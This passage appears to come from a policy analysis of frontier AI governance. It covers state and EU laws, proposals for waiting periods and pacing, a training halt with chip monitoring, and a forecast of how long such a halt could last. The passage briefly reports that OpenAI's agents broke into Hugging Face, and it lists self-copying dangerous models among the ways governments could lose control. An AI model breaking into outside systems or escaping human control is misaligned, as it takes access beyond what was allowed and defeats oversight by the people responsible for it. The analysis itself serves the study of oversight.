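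| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP for models with "systemic risk" | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

Six of the seven developers known to be within six months of the frontier are American, and all six easily pass the revenue test. Probably five of them also pass the American compute test. Epoch AI estimates that xAI passed it with Grok-3, and Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it suggests that some exceeded it. OpenAI, Google and Meta have more than enough chips. Amazon is the doubtful case. Its open model Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations. That is at the European threshold and a tenth of the American one, though Amazon may have trained something larger.

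Kaplan's statement also shows a gap in the state laws. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used too little compute to count as frontier models.

The revenue test leaves out developers with strong models and few sales. SSI, which has no product, could train a frontier model in California without having to publish a safety framework.

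The largest gap in the state laws is foreign developers that publish open weights. Moonshot AI and all five borderline developers are Chinese, and a state attorney general has little power over a start-up in Beijing, even if it passes both tests. In practice, the state laws reach five or six of the 7 to 12 developers near the frontier. Of those five or six, only Amazon has recently published weights at that level.

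The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer has its headquarters, and publishing the weights does not exempt a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission could fine Moonshot AI or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market, but people who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies.

The European rules also do not cover most people who modify models. Gomes says that someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, but removing safeguards takes very little computing. Fine-tuning Ergo on 100 million tokens, for example, takes about a 300,000th of the operations estimated for its pretraining. Regulators will also have more models to supervise if, as Kumar and Manning expect, the number above the European threshold more than doubles by the end of 2028.

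Congress could also override the state laws. A bipartisan draft bill would block such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

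The lead lawmakers behind the three state laws want more than these laws provide. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they called on the frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. They think such coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Slowing down together

Many people who work at the laboratories also want to be able to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei,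 SSI's Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). The signatories wanted to prepare for a later slowdown and, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement did not call for an immediate one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. A single company can still slow down. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

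Amodei proposed a more detailed plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for legislation:

- Developers assess the risks of each new frontier model, including when they start training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test it.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
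- A speed limit prevents models from improving their successors without human involvement.
- The government can block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a much more capable new model to help build future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

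Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

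### The wait and the open-closed lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the public frontier when its weights came out, about as long as the shortest wait Amodei suggests. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the wait starts when a company finishes training a model and restricts the company's internal use of it, while the open-closed lag starts only when the public gets the closed model.

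Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January 2027 and has to wait 90 days, until 1 April, before using it for AI research. If it releases the model to customers on 1 January and an open model catches up in 64 days, anyone can use the open one for AI research from 6 March. Outsiders then have 26 days in which they can do what the company may not. If the company releases its model on 1 February instead, the open one arrives on 6 April and the company starts first. With w for the wait, r for the delay before public release and L for the lag, the company gets to use its model no later than outsiders get an equivalent as long as:

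w ≤ r + L

If the lag is four months, a 90-day wait would meet this condition even with immediate release. A wait of six months or more would require either a longer delay before release or a law that also bound users of open models. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only its own research, so a rival could still use a newly released Claude model as a customer within those two weeks unless Anthropic prevented it.

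### Objections to the waiting period

Some critics think the wait is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the wait’s effect with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table shows the median delays.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
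| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He welcomes the waiting period but believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

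Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI became unstoppable after six more generations of Claude, 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a compromise in which one laboratory stops its capability research, moves those researchers to alignment and products, and invites the other laboratories to follow. If none did, it would start again. This would limit the laboratory's losses, but it would need enough of a lead to absorb them. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

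Amodei has also found little support in Washington so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

How long a slowdown lasts determines who has to join it. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that the United States could slow down for about a month without losing its lead, so an agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be enough at first. The evidence on lags supports this. In early December, the best Chinese model was about three months behind on Raschka's measure. A reply to Abu Baker notes that a closed model had passed K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch AI's index six months before Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro.

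If the three leaders stopped improving for six months and everyone else kept up their present pace, the other four to nine developers within six months of the frontier would reach the leaders' current level. Some might take longer without new American models to learn from, and the leaders would have some extra time because of their unreleased models. But a slowdown of more than a few months needs the Chinese developers or their government to take part, and one of several years would probably have to include everyone who could train a frontier-level model in that time.

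### A halt on training

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what governments would need for a complete halt. He starts from an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Devices on the hardware would check that nobody used the chips for banned training. Governments would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that made the threshold less effective, such as work on more efficient training. Each state would enforce the rules at home and let others verify that it did.

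People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. This exemption makes the plan cheaper and is possible because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips in large, visible clusters. If a dangerous model's weights got out, inspectors would have to find clusters of only a few chips, then detect dangerous work on each one or confirm that it ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult.

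Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Evasion of monitoring |
| Compute thresholds | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI or more computing at inference | Training across scattered clusters; failed limits on research | |
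| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Public dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Many of these problems make others worse. For example, better algorithms allow training on smaller clusters, so governments have to inspect those too, and intrusive inspections make states more likely to refuse. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors monitoring AI would have to look for something much smaller than a missile silo, perhaps inside military data centres.

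The ratings are Barnett's judgements and don't include probabilities. The five in the first column are convincing because nobody can make researchers forget a published method or prove that every copy of a model is gone. The political ratings are less certain, since a refusal of inspections could last for decades even if it is reversible in principle. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and so recommends acting early.

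Rules on who may use a model have the same weakness as a halt after a release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field and purpose, with each system placed in the highest tier that any of these criteria indicates. Only vetted organisations could use top-tier systems, through services that record their activity. This could work for closed models, but 10,000 to 100,000 actors can run the best open model, and inspections that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 100 to 1,000.

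### Can a few chip suppliers make up for many developers?

The best argument that governance remains feasible is that the number of developers hardly matters as long as they all need chips from the same few factories. Barnett himself calls this concentration an asset and wants governments to preserve it by controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. He also wants them to encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

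Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, take the argument furthest with a plan to stop making new AI chips. Chip factories are expensive, fragile and hard to hide, so rival states could check that they had shut down, for example by satellite or by monitoring their electricity use. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to this, or to tracking shipments and inspecting data centres. There are no working prototypes yet of devices that report a chip's location or restrict its use. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the plan could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without controls on existing chips, depending on how soon governments adopt it.

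By December 2026, chips already sold had made the plan much less effective. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^28 operations to train with today's methods, a hundred times as many as a 10^26-operation frontier model. At 40 per cent utilisation, a nine-month run of that size needs about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than that at the end of 2025. Each could train the model without any more chips, though it would have to give up nearly all its other work for nine months.

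Falling compute requirements also limit what a ban on chip production can do. If each year the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold and training becomes six times as efficient, the number of training runs the world could do at a fixed level of capability grows about 16-fold a year. A perfect ban on new chips would still leave sixfold annual growth, so without limits on research it would remove only about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

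Some of the chips already sold are also hard to find. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until American prosecutors broke it up. At $24,000 to $48,000 each, that would be 3,300 to 6,700 chips.

A production ban would not affect K3.1 Pro or any other model that people have already downloaded. Controlling chip suppliers therefore mainly helps to limit how fast new actors can start training models and to keep the largest training runs visible.

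### A worked forecast

To forecast whether a rule can work, an analyst specifies the rule, which actors could defeat it and how many of them it can tolerate, then projects when their number will exceed that limit. This section uses the example of a halt that begins on 1 January 2028 and resembles the one Scher and colleagues proposed. The halt fails if even one actor trains a dangerous model on a hidden cluster.

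The halt has to begin before anyone has trained such a model. The formula that converts a follower's compute shortage into a lag can also be used to estimate when that might happen. The leaders would reach a level that takes K times the compute of today's frontier in 12 × ln K ÷ ln 26 months.

Nobody knows the right value of K. If it is 10, the leaders arrive in August 2027 and the halt comes too late. If it is 100, they arrive in about 17 months, in May 2028, four months after the halt. If it is 1,000, they arrive in January 2029. But The Straits Times also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that help doubled the pace of the whole frontier, all three dates would fall before January 2028.

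A halt that begins in time lasts until methods are good enough for a hidden cluster. The waiting time in years is:

t = ln(C* ÷ U) ÷ ln g

C* is the number of operations the model needs today, U is the number the hidden cluster can perform in one run, and g is the yearly improvement in efficiency. If C* is 10^28, efficiency has to improve 540-fold, because a hidden cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents can perform only about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in nine months. The table gives the year the hidden run could start. In the columns for limited research, g falls to 1.7 when the halt begins.

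| Value of g before the halt | 2,000 chips, research continues | 2,000 chips, research limited | 20,000 chips, research continues | 20,000 chips, research limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2032 | 2037 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 6 | 2030 | 2036 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 10 | 2029 | 2035 | 2028 | 2030 |

Limits on research matter more here than the exact value of g. Finding the larger clusters also helps a lot. A site with 20,000 chips would draw about 22 megawatts and one with 2,000 about 2 megawatts, so inspectors are more likely to miss the smaller one. A hidden group that started from K3.1 Pro would save little compute, since the model accounts for only about a hundredth of what the group needs. A group whose methods were a year behind the best would need about a year longer if research continued.

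These dates can give a rough probability. If a forecaster gives the three values of K equal weight and even odds to progress doubling in pace, the halt has a one in three chance of beginning in time. It lasts at least three years, until January 2031, in half of the table's twelve cases. If those cases are equally likely, the chance that the halt begins in time and lasts that long is about one in six. That chance rises to two in three if progress doesn't speed up, inspectors find every cluster larger than 2,000 chips, and the research limits work. If progress doubles in pace, the chance is close to zero. All of these estimates assume that governments sign the agreement, and whether they will is a separate and probably harder question.

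Several observable events should change the forecast:

- A smaller developer matches K3.1 Pro and reports using far fewer than 10^25 operations. That would support a high value of g and bring the dates in the table forward.
- A decentralised project trains a good model with more than 10^24 operations, over ten times the size of such projects in mid-2025. Small hidden clusters could then work together.
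- Governments require new chips to report their location, or the United States and China exchange lists of their data centres. If this lowered the largest plausible hidden cluster from 20,000 chips to 2,000, the halt would last more than a year longer with research continuing and about four years longer with research limited.
- OpenAI and Google adopt a waiting period, or Anthropic extends its own. By Lifland's estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would give negotiators about two more months before AI fully automated AI research.
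- METR finds that the length of task AI can complete is doubling much faster than every 3.6 months. The halt would then have to begin sooner.
- Someone publishes or steals the weights of a model that is already dangerous enough. A halt on training could still prevent stronger models, but governments would have to control the use of that one on every small cluster that could run it.
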